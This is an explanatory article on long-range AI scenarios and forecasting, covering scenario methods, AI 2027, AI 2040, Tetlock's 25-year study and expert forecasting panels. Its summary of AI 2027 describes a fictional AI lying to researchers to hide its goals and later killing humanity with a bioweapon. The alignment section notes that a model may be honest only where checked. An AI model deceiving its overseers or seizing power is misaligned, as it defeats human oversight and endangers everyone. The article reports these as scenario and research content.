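# Long-range AI scenarios: forecasting advanced AI a decade or more ahead

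## What is a long-range AI scenario?

A long-range AI scenario is a connected account of how artificial intelligence, and the world's response to it, could unfold over ten years or more. It describes what AI systems can do in a given year, how companies and governments react, and what that reaction makes possible or rules out the following year. Think tanks, forecasting groups and government offices publish such scenarios. Some mean them as predictions, others as ways to test policies or argue for a plan, and readers can easily mistake one for another.

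A scenario also differs from a forecast, though the two often appear together. A *forecast* gives the probability of an event by a given date, so anyone can score it once the date has passed. In July 2026, for example, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research, according to a summary of an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). This means he saw a 50% chance of it happening by then. A forecast's *horizon* is the time between making it and the date it concerns, in this case about two and a half years. A *scenario* links many such claims by cause and effect, and usually leaves most of them without a probability.

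### Origins of the method

Scenario planning grew out of Cold War defence work. *Scenario planning*, a short history on the website of the American research institute SRI, credits Herman Kahn, then at the RAND Corporation, as is usual. It adds that SRI was among the first to formalise the technique for businesses and governments, and that Royal Dutch Shell used SRI's approach. SRI has an obvious interest in that second claim. In the 1970s, Pierre Wack, a planner at Shell, developed the version that later became the corporate standard.

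Kahn later co-founded the Hudson Institute. The institute's *The Use of Scenarios* says that a scenario should start from a reasonable version of the present, and that the people in it should behave as analysts and policymakers expect decision-makers to behave. This is in tension with its advice that writers should not keep to the most probable course, because real history includes sequences of events that most observers would have found implausible beforehand, and sometimes still find implausible afterwards.

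AI scenarios grew out of this work, sometimes directly. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, modeled its scenarios of advanced AI on a RAND study of emerging technology and Shell's 2025 energy scenarios.

### Terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means, roughly, AI that matches skilled humans at most cognitive work, but definitions vary considerably. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight. Language models largely drafted this RAND review, and human researchers checked it. The review defines AGI as a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as humans, across many fields. A stricter definition requires AI to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Looser definitions depend only on AI's effects, such as a change as large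 as the Industrial Revolution.

Sarma and colleagues also distinguish three moments that forecasters often treat as one: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when people use it widely; and when it measurably changes the economy or the balance of power. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

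*Superintelligence* is AI much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of AI progress, defines "much better" as a lead over the best humans that is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and forecasters disagree mostly about its speed. In the AI Futures Project's account, AI first takes over all the coding at an AI company, then takes over judging which experiments are worth running, and then improves itself without human researchers. A fast takeoff driven by AI systems improving AI research is called an *intelligence explosion*. A fast takeoff usually needs a feedback loop in which each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. Whether the loop continues depends on whether the systems'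 research judgement improves faster than good new ideas become harder to find. The AI Futures Project's simulations range from a takeoff lasting a few months to one that stalls until more hardware arrives.

*Compute* refers to that hardware and the operations it performs to train and run AI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) measures compute in floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications a program carries out, and estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ of them.

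An AI system is *aligned* if its goals and behaviour are those its developers or users intend. Alignment is hard to check, because a model that behaves honestly throughout training may have honesty as a stable goal, or it may have learned to be honest only about what its examiners can verify, and the two can look the same from the outside.

### Three kinds of scenario

*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson and colleagues, 2006) sorts scenarios by whether their users need to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a predetermined target. *The field of scenarios* (Goeminne and Mutombo) pairs these questions with predictive, explorative and normative thinking, respectively. In *Plan A*, a list of suggested research on AI scenarios, Larsen (2026) prefers the term "prescriptive" for scenarios that lay out a concrete plan.

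A *predictive scenario* is its writers' best guess at what will happen. Kokotajlo and his co-authors published AI 2027 as a predictive scenario in April 2025, with predictive accuracy as their stated goal. They say they started from the present and repeatedly asked what would happen next, one period at a time, until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and started again, many times. They also drew on comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments and companies.

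AI 2027 follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that focuses on building AI to speed up AI research. In 2027 its systems automate coding and then research itself. China steals one of its models, which leads the US government to get involved. OpenBrain's researchers then discover that their AI has been lying about the results of work that could expose its real goals. The discovery leaks, and the company and its government overseers must choose between continuing and returning to a weaker model. In the race ending, they continue. The US deploys the AI throughout its government and military and lets it build a robot economy, and once the AI has enough robots, it kills all humans with a bioweapon. In the slowdown ending, the US pools its computing power, brings in outside researchers and switches to systems whose written reasoning humans can monitor. The resulting superintelligence obeys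 a small committee of executives and officials, who use their power in ways that are largely good for the world.

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the modal forecast for AGI, meaning the single most likely year, and the median forecasts were somewhat later, according to a note added in November 2025. Readers can easily mistake the title for an even bet on 2027. The medians were later because AGI could arrive decades after the date of writing but not before it, which gives the probabilities a long tail on one side. The slowdown ending is also less of a prediction than the rest of the scenario. The race ending was written first, without aiming for any particular outcome, and the slowdown ending was added to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

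An *exploratory scenario* is one of a set of contrasting futures, none presented as the most likely. The UK Government Office for Science published such a set, *AI Scenarios 2030*, in June 2026. For an earlier version in 2023, the office picked five important and highly uncertain factors and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 possible combinations. Its analysts checked every outcome against every other and removed the incoherent combinations, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 update uses six factors: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation. AI progress slows in two of its five scenarios and continues in another two. In the fifth, called Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030, and misaligned systems pose severe risks.

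The office assigns no likelihoods to its scenarios, citing *deep uncertainty*, a situation in which informed people cannot agree on how to model the problem, how probable the outcomes are or how to value them. It also leaves out anything the British government might do, so that officials can test a policy against each scenario.

Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* introduced AI Pathways, a smaller set of two plausible futures for 2035, meant as neither predictions nor endorsements. In the Tool AI future, developers build powerful systems with little ability to act on their own, and society gets many of the benefits people expect from AGI without building it. In the d/acc future, named for decentralized, democratic and defensive acceleration, progress comes from the bottom up and emphasizes protective technologies. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both scenarios after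 interviewing experts, and the institute turned key milestones from each into questions on the forecasting site Metaculus so that people could assign probabilities to them. These scenarios are less neutral than the British set. Petrini and Erkers chose directions that they thought people often mention but rarely work out in detail, and nearly every expert they interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term.

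A *prescriptive scenario* describes what would follow if someone adopted a recommended policy. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A* and published in July 2026, is the most detailed example for AI. Its six authors call it primarily a recommendation and say it is not their best guess about the future, but they do predict what would happen once governments adopted the plan. Those predictions are a *conditional forecast*, a forecast of one event on the assumption that another happens. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and contributed some text to the new scenario, explains that *AI 2040* assumes the United States makes only good choices, while every other country behaves naturally and cheats when it would benefit from doing so. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the authors put the chance of Plan A or something like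 it at 5 to 20 percent, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if governments carry it out.

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) starts from much the same position as *AI 2027*. In 2029, with an intelligence explosion close, the US and China agree to slow down together and to let each other verify it. Without that deal, superintelligence would have come in 2030, according to the post that launched the scenario. Companies publish their AI research, and dozens of firms around the world catch up with the leaders. In the early 2030s the two governments gradually raise a shared ceiling on capability, and in the middle of the decade they stop at AI about as good as the top human experts. These systems take over most work. By 2036–37 only 8 percent of Americans have jobs, and a public dividend replaces wages. Meanwhile, a vast number of copies work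 on alignment. The *handover*, the point at which humans give AI systems decisions that they can no longer check or easily take back, comes around 2040. In this scenario, those decisions include the final say over nuclear weapons, while elected and party leaders keep control of everyday policy. Superintelligence follows the same year. Alexander adds that this last step comes so soon only for the sake of the narrative, and that if the AI systems asked to wait until 2100, people should let them. The 2040 in the title is therefore not a forecast date in the way 2027 was.

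### What changes at about ten years

Up to about 2030, a scenario writer can rely largely on extending measured trends. The Government Office for Science cites one from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The length of software task that leading models complete on their own about half the time rose from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. At that pace, it would reach about 240 years of one person's work by January 2030, which is still conceivable as a very large software project. By January 2040, the task would take a person longer than the age of the universe. That figure no longer describes a meaningful task, so the writer needs a different method for the 2030s.

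A long-range AI scenario describes a chain of events in which each event changes the next. Once AI systems do the research, the pace of progress depends on how good the previous generation of systems was, so trends measured under human researchers become less reliable for forecasting. Faster progress then changes the economy, which changes politics. Alexander calculates that if, in the world of AI 2040, the American and Chinese economies started at equal size and grew by 150 and 100 percent a year respectively, the American economy would be about nine times the size of China's after ten years. Neither government could ignore a gap like that, so in the scenario both agree to limit growth as well as AI.

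Politics in turn affects the technology, so an author who misjudges the politics of 2029 will also get the technology of 2035 wrong. The largest single effect in AI 2040 is a ten-year delay in superintelligence, from 2030 to 2040, which results entirely from a decision by two governments. Kokotajlo pointed out to Rodriguez that compute keeps accumulating during a slowdown, so if the agreement failed, the race would resume with ten or even a hundred times as much compute and would run faster than before.

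Ten years is only a rule of thumb for where the long range begins. Kokotajlo and his co-authors describe automated research, political crisis and superintelligence within three years of their starting date, and the British Take-Off scenario describes similar developments by 2030. If progress slowed sharply instead, simple trends might remain useful well into the 2030s. But a longer horizon does require the writer to decide how governments respond. The Government Office for Science can hold British policy fixed for four years in order to test it, but a scenario in which governments never react to fourteen years of rapid AI progress would fail the Hudson Institute's test of plausibility.

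## How accurate have forecasts ten or more years ahead been?

Few people have checked the accuracy of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. Most of these forecasts included no probabilities, and the rest could not be scored for at least a decade. The best evidence comes from a small study of world politics, in which specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons well but did no better than educated generalists on national borders. The detailed AI forecasts that people have scored cover only about three years.

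### A 25-year test in world politics

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began asking experts for the probabilities of political events, mostly one to five years away. He also asked a few questions about the next 25 years, and the last of those forecast periods ended in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports how accurate those 25-year forecasts were.

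Thirteen people took part in 1988, four of them specialists in nuclear proliferation. Of the 34 who took part in 1997, eleven were specialists in nuclear proliferation and nine in secession and border disputes. In both years the forecasters considered 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, and estimated the chance that each would declare itself a nuclear power and prove it with a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. Three did so, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes, nine of which had happened by 2022.

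Tetlock and his co-authors scored each forecast with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. As a benchmark, they also scored an imaginary forecaster who gave every country the true average rate of change. This is hard to beat because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known that rate.

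| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: true average rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: true average rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The specialists were clearly better than the other forecasters at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, even 25 years ahead. At that range, they gave an average probability of 72 percent to countries that did and 9 percent to countries that did not, while the other forecasters gave 52 and 13 percent. When specialists gave a country a probability above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the others, so their advantage did not come simply from predicting proliferation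 more often.

On borders, the specialists had no advantage, and everyone's error grew about two and a half times as fast with the horizon. After 25 years, the forecasters were only slightly ahead of the benchmark. Tetlock and colleagues suggest one plausible explanation: building a bomb depends on well-understood engineering, whereas political scientists have no comparably firm account of why borders move.

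### Why slow-moving subjects helped

The researchers chose these subjects because they wanted questions harder than whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb but easier than who would be the American president in 25 years. They looked for what they call slow-motion variables, where between 5 and 25 percent of cases change over 25 years.

When a variable changes slowly, its present state is a good guide to its distant future. A country that has a weapons programme and a hostile neighbour will probably still have both in ten years. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea would do so in five to ten years. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea first tested one in 2006, nine years after the forecast.

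AI's abilities have been growing too fast for AI to count as a slow-motion variable, one where a forecaster can assume that next year will look much like this one. AGI also has no base rate, meaning a record of how often similar events have happened. By 1988, specialists could learn from several countries that had built nuclear weapons and others that had tried and given up, but nobody has yet seen an intelligence explosion or an international slowdown of AI.

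Even for slow-moving subjects, the evidence is thin. Tetlock and his co-authors acknowledge that their samples were small, that they measured expertise crudely from what people said about their own careers, and that forecasters had a poor probability scale and too little time. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points. They had to round anything closer to zero than to 10 percent down to zero, so 65 percent of all their answers were zero. The authors also concede that they asked fairly easy questions about a fairly calm period.

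The calm can make the people who expected it look more skilled than they are. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of someone using a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5 percent on average, and the other forecasters put it at 13 percent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If someone had used one by 2007, the specialists would have scored worse than the others (0.85 against 0.73, where lower is better). With only one outcome to go on, no one can tell whether the specialists judged the risk well or were lucky.

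### How yearly risks add up

Long horizons also make the arithmetic of probability less intuitive. Suppose an event has a probability f of happening in any one year, and that the years are independent. The chance that it does not happen in a given year is 1 − f, and the chance that it does not happen in any of T years is (1 − f)^T. The chance that it happens at least once is whatever remains:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

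In an example from Tetlock and colleagues, a 1 percent yearly chance of nuclear war becomes a 63.4 percent chance over a century. One common mistake is to add the yearly figures, which makes war certain within 100 years. Another is to average them, which leaves the risk for the century at 1 percent. Adding always overstates the total, and the error is obvious when the yearly risk is high. At 10 percent a year, adding gives 150 percent after fifteen years, while the correct figure is 79 percent.

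The forecasters' estimates in the study were closer to the formula than to simple addition, but most of those who started at 10 percent or more for the first five years raised their estimates too little for the later periods. This fits people's well-known tendency to stay close to the first number they write down.

For AI, a constant yearly risk is hard to defend as an assumption, because the systems and the rules for using them keep changing. A forecaster can instead estimate a separate risk for each year and multiply the yearly chances that nothing happens. The calculation is easy, but estimating the risk in, say, 2037 is the difficult part of the forecast.

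### Why so few old forecasts can be scored

Before the 25-year results came out, Luke Muehlhauser looked for a broader record in a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He had noticed that most arguments about whether long-range forecasting is possible rested on anecdotes, with each side listing old predictions that seemed to support its view.

Muehlhauser searched for studies that had systematically scored large collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead, and found a few, all with serious flaws. He then gathered old forecasting exercises to score himself, but decided the results would not be worth the effort. He also commissioned a new study from researchers who had already published one of the more transparent evaluations. That study was also hard to learn from, partly because it treated every forecast as a claim that something would first happen around a given year,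 which led to some odd verdicts. He advised against drawing any major conclusion from it.

Vague wording was a large part of why forecasts were hard to check. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. It is harder to check a 1964 forecast that automation would progress from menial robots to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, because it is unclear whether a machine that beats people at chess but can do nothing else would count. Some precise forecasts were also hard to check. One from 1967 predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the available sources had different figures, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

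The forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Getting half of one's predictions right is a good result for someone who gave each a 50 percent chance, but a poor one for someone who gave each 90 percent. Most collections had no benchmark either, so a forecaster could do well by predicting only easy things. Hardly anyone had planned to check the answers, so Muehlhauser doubted that the forecasters had much reason to try to be accurate.

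He thought Tetlock's work came closest to avoiding these problems, although few of its forecasts then extended ten years ahead. In a 2015 book with Dan Gardner, Tetlock wrote that there was no evidence anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years ahead, apart from the obvious and the occasional lucky hit. The later results on nuclear weapons are better than this view suggests, but the results on borders give less reason to revise it.

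The research group Arb scored technology predictions by several futurists, rating each from 0 for clearly wrong to 2 for clearly right, with 1 for an ambiguous result or a near miss. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) cites Arb's score of 0.82 for the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose predictions were made an average of 36 years ahead. That score is respectable for predictions made so far ahead, but it depends on how the judges read loosely worded claims and cannot show whether Asimov was overconfident.

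### Predictions that stay 15 to 25 years away

Predictions about AI have the same weaknesses. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made over several decades. Experts and non-experts alike most often predicted that it would arrive 15 to 25 years after the date of their forecast. A date at that distance is close enough to interest an audience, but the forecaster will not soon have to explain a failure.

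The pattern is a good reason to distrust a confident date, but the data cannot support much more than that. Armstrong and Sotala could only use published predictions, and researchers who think AI is a century away, or impossible to date, have less reason to publish a date. Forecasters also meant different things by human-level AI and seldom gave probabilities. Old failures do not show that newer predictions will fail too, and a 2010 prediction that AI was twenty years away could still come true by 2030.

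### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was an attempt to collect long-range forecasts that people could score properly later. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. *Superforecasters* are people with an unusually good record of short-range forecasting, generally no more than two years ahead.

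The participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams, where they explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay for accuracy, so they paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would say. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster 1 percent, with the widest disagreement over AI. The experts were not a neutral sample of their fields, since about 42 percent of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which pays particular attention to such risks, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

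The tournament also included short-range questions, so that the organisers could see whether accuracy over two years predicted accuracy over eight or 28. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened. The first three rows cover tests of language models on competition mathematics, exam questions in many subjects and the comprehension of long texts.

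| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results surprised the superforecasters in the same direction, which suggests that they misjudged how fast AI was progressing. A single surprise, even on an outcome given a 2.3 percent chance, could be bad luck. The four results are related, though, so they should not count as four separate failures. The experts judged the pace better but were still surprised.

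Experts are not always better than superforecasters at predicting new technology. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. Experts may tend to expect rapid progress in their own fields, which would explain why they did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on climate technology.

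Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical individual in either group did worse than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend. The institute notes that many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit simple rules.

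Participants' short-range accuracy was almost unrelated to their long-range beliefs, which is the most important result for long-range forecasting. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried about 2100 than the least accurate. So the early results do not settle which group to believe about extinction, even though one group did better on AI.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that months of discussion barely changed anyone's mind. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. In 2023, the newsletter Predictions went further, arguing that the tournament's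 long-range numbers read more like opinion polls than forecasts. That seems fair for now, although these forecasts, unlike ordinary poll answers, can be scored on set dates.

### Two AI scenarios compared with events

Scenarios are harder to score than lists of probabilities, but two by Daniel Kokotajlo are detailed enough to try scoring. He published the first, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. It describes each year from 2022 to 2026.

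*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* extracts 35 of the scenario's predictions for 2022 to 2024 and grades them against events. By its yearly counts, 19 were right, 9 were ambiguous or partly right, and 7 were wrong. The share fully right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024.

Kokotajlo correctly expected that AI companies would earn enough by 2023 to recover their training costs within about a year, and his estimate of the computing power behind the largest training run of 2024 was close. He wrongly expected the hype to be fading by 2024 and many new chip factories to have ended the chip shortage. The evaluation found his technical claims generally more accurate than his claims about society, and his view of AI's abilities, if anything, too cautious. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out other errors. For example, the United States limited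 chip exports to China earlier than in the scenario, and the wave of AI propaganda he predicted did not arrive. Scott Alexander wrote that piece and also helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge.

This is an impressive record for a story written in 2021, but the evaluator spent only about an hour grading it, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after hearing from Eli Lifland, who later wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo also gave no probabilities for the 35 claims, so the count cannot measure how well calibrated he was.

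*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) is the main scoring of *AI 2027*, and it is by Lifland and Kokotajlo, who also co-wrote the scenario. They estimated that measurable progress over the scenario's first months had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Most of the descriptive claims had proved accurate, such as the prediction that companies would find coding agents useful but unreliable. But they had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the real lead looked more like zero to two months.

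The 65 percent figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 measured predictions were about compute, which grew nearly as fast as expected. To keep compute from dominating, the self-assessment averaged within each category first. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The self-assessment used the less flattering method, which is reassuring.

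At least one measure may also be too harsh. According to the AI Futures Project (2026), the forecasters had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up programmers in early 2025, before a METR study suggested that the effect was smaller. Some of the real progress that year therefore only brought the speedup to the level they had assumed at the start.

At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, its 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in compute and research staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The grading does not test these new forecasts. It covers only the months before the scenario's most contentious events, for which the authors mostly extended trends they could already see.

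### From five years to fifteen

A good record over one to five years is some reason to trust a forecaster's longer-range forecasts. It shows that the forecaster understands the subject and can use that understanding to make testable predictions. Tetlock and colleagues found that the proliferation specialists, who were ahead after five years, were still ahead after 25, and their data suggest that accuracy declines more slowly for forecasters who start well. Kokotajlo's views on the 2030s should therefore get more weight than those of someone who has been wrong about everything since 2021.

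If enough people make forecasts, a few will look accurate by luck alone, and nobody scores the scenarios that everyone has forgotten. Forecasting even one year ahead is difficult. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025. Forecasts for 2025 on the blog Planned Obsolescence were somewhat too high for test scores and much too low for revenue. In January 2026 its author forecast the length of software task AI could complete by the end of the year, and *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that this forecast already looked too low by early March.

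Errors in a growth rate are also much harder to see over a short period. A comment below Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading quotes Alexander on an older model of AI progress by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Her estimates of spending and hardware prices were close, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year. Alexander put the real figure at about 200 percent, which means their efficiency tripled every year. After one year, the two rates give results that differ by a factor of 2.3, which a critic might excuse as noise. The factor grows to about 65 after five years and about 280,000 after fifteen.

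If a scenario gets the pace of events wrong by a constant factor, its dates will be further off for more distant events. For example, if events move at 65 percent of the predicted speed, an event predicted in two years happens about a year late, and one predicted in fifteen years happens about eight years late. Dates can be corrected this simply only if the pace stays constant, and the main claim of many AI scenarios is that the pace will change.

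The largest difficulty is that forecasting the 2030s may require different knowledge. From 2021 to 2025, a forecaster could do well by understanding how companies turn compute into better models. A forecast for 2040 also depends on whether AI can take over research, whether governments intervene and whether anyone can control the resulting systems. *What 2026 Looks Like* was more accurate about technology than about society even over three years, which is discouraging for scenarios that depend heavily on politics.

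Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main gaps, which can be filled only by waiting for more forecasts to resolve. The next group of tournament questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. The organisers plan to measure long-range accuracy in 2050, ten years after the handover in *AI 2040*.

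## What do experts expect of AI by 2040 and 2050?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. Panel members answer new forecasting questions about once a month. In spring 2026, the panel's experts thought AI in 2040 would most likely matter about as much as electricity, and their answers imply roughly a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. Both results depend on how the institute worded its questions. AI has already progressed faster in mathematics than most of the panel expected.

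### Who sits on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute looked for people policymakers would be likely to consult, such as highly cited researchers and staff at leading AI companies. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions for comparison.

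Each survey has five or six questions and takes the median expert 44 minutes. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of answers, and the institute also pays prizes for accuracy. The institute plans to continue the surveys for at least three years and repeat old questions so it can track whether the same people change their minds, which a one-off survey cannot show.

Among the people who accepted the invitation, 28 percent had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14 percent of everyone invited, and only 8 percent worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18 percent. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for both differences, and the main results barely changed. Forecasts also differed little between professions, which is surprising because economists have a reputation as sceptics about AI. Individual experts disagreed much more. Their disagreement accounts for about half of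 the total variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the other half.

### How much AI will matter in 2040

The panel's broadest question uses the Technological Richter Scale, on which the statistician Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, as a "technology of the decade". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the average probabilities from the survey of April and May 2026 for the three highest levels:

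| AI's importance in 2040 | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 8, technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| Level 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| Level 10, technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

That leaves a 30 percent chance, in the experts' view, that AI will matter no more than credit cards or some lesser technology.

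The institute had asked the same question nine months earlier. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed. The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely grew from 38 to 53 percent. These changes are small, but some participants moved their forecasts by more than one level, with 15 percent raising them and 11 percent lowering them.

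### A 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050

In the same survey, the institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 standards, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
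- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 percent probability. Asked when this would happen if it happens before 2100, experts gave a median answer of 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

Readers can easily take 2050 for the date by which experts see an even chance of AGI, and the institute's own heading for the result encourages this. But the dates are conditional forecasts, so they leave out the 20 percent chance that the panel never agrees before 2100. To include it, multiply:

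P(AGI by a given year) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by that year, if before 2100)

Multiplying the medians gives 20 percent by 2039, 40 percent by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the probability reaches 50 percent in the later 2050s. This only approximates what a typical panellist believes, but it is closer than the headline figure.

The definition also pushes the date back. A system that beat nearly all professionals in every office job except one would fail the test, as would a system that its developer kept for internal use. Kokotajlo's median of 2028 for the full automation of AI research concerns a single occupation, so a panellist could accept it and still answer 2050, though anyone who expects an intelligence explosion would expect the other occupations to follow quickly. The institute is not quite consistent about its target, since a footnote to its summary describes AGI as beating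 *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That sets a higher standard of performance but is vaguer about how much work the system must be able to do.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI, meaning one in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. Panellists answered once on the assumption that AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI a capable assistant to human workers, and once on the assumption that it is rapid, producing AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's answers:

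| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panellists' written reasons help explain the fivefold gap in the later columns. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules first.

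The panel thinks those smaller accidents are likely. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70 percent. The public gave only 35 percent, although it is generally more pessimistic about AI's effect on the country. Forecasters were most often thinking of cyberattacks and of errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

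To get a single figure for catastrophe from the table, a reader would also need to know how likely slow and rapid progress are. The institute tried to find this out in its first survey, but the question it asked did not work.

### Asking what the panel will say

Forecasters in 2030 may well disagree about whether progress has been rapid, so the institute chose to settle the question by the panel's own future opinion. The tournament's question about whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists is also settled by opinion, with one judge instead of several hundred.

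The first LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030 and asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one as the best match. The average answers were 23 percent for rapid and 28 percent for slow. These figures are predicted shares of panelists, though Murphy and colleagues first reported them as the chances that experts gave to each scenario. The two are different, just as a forecast that a candidate will get 55 percent of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55 percent chance of winning.

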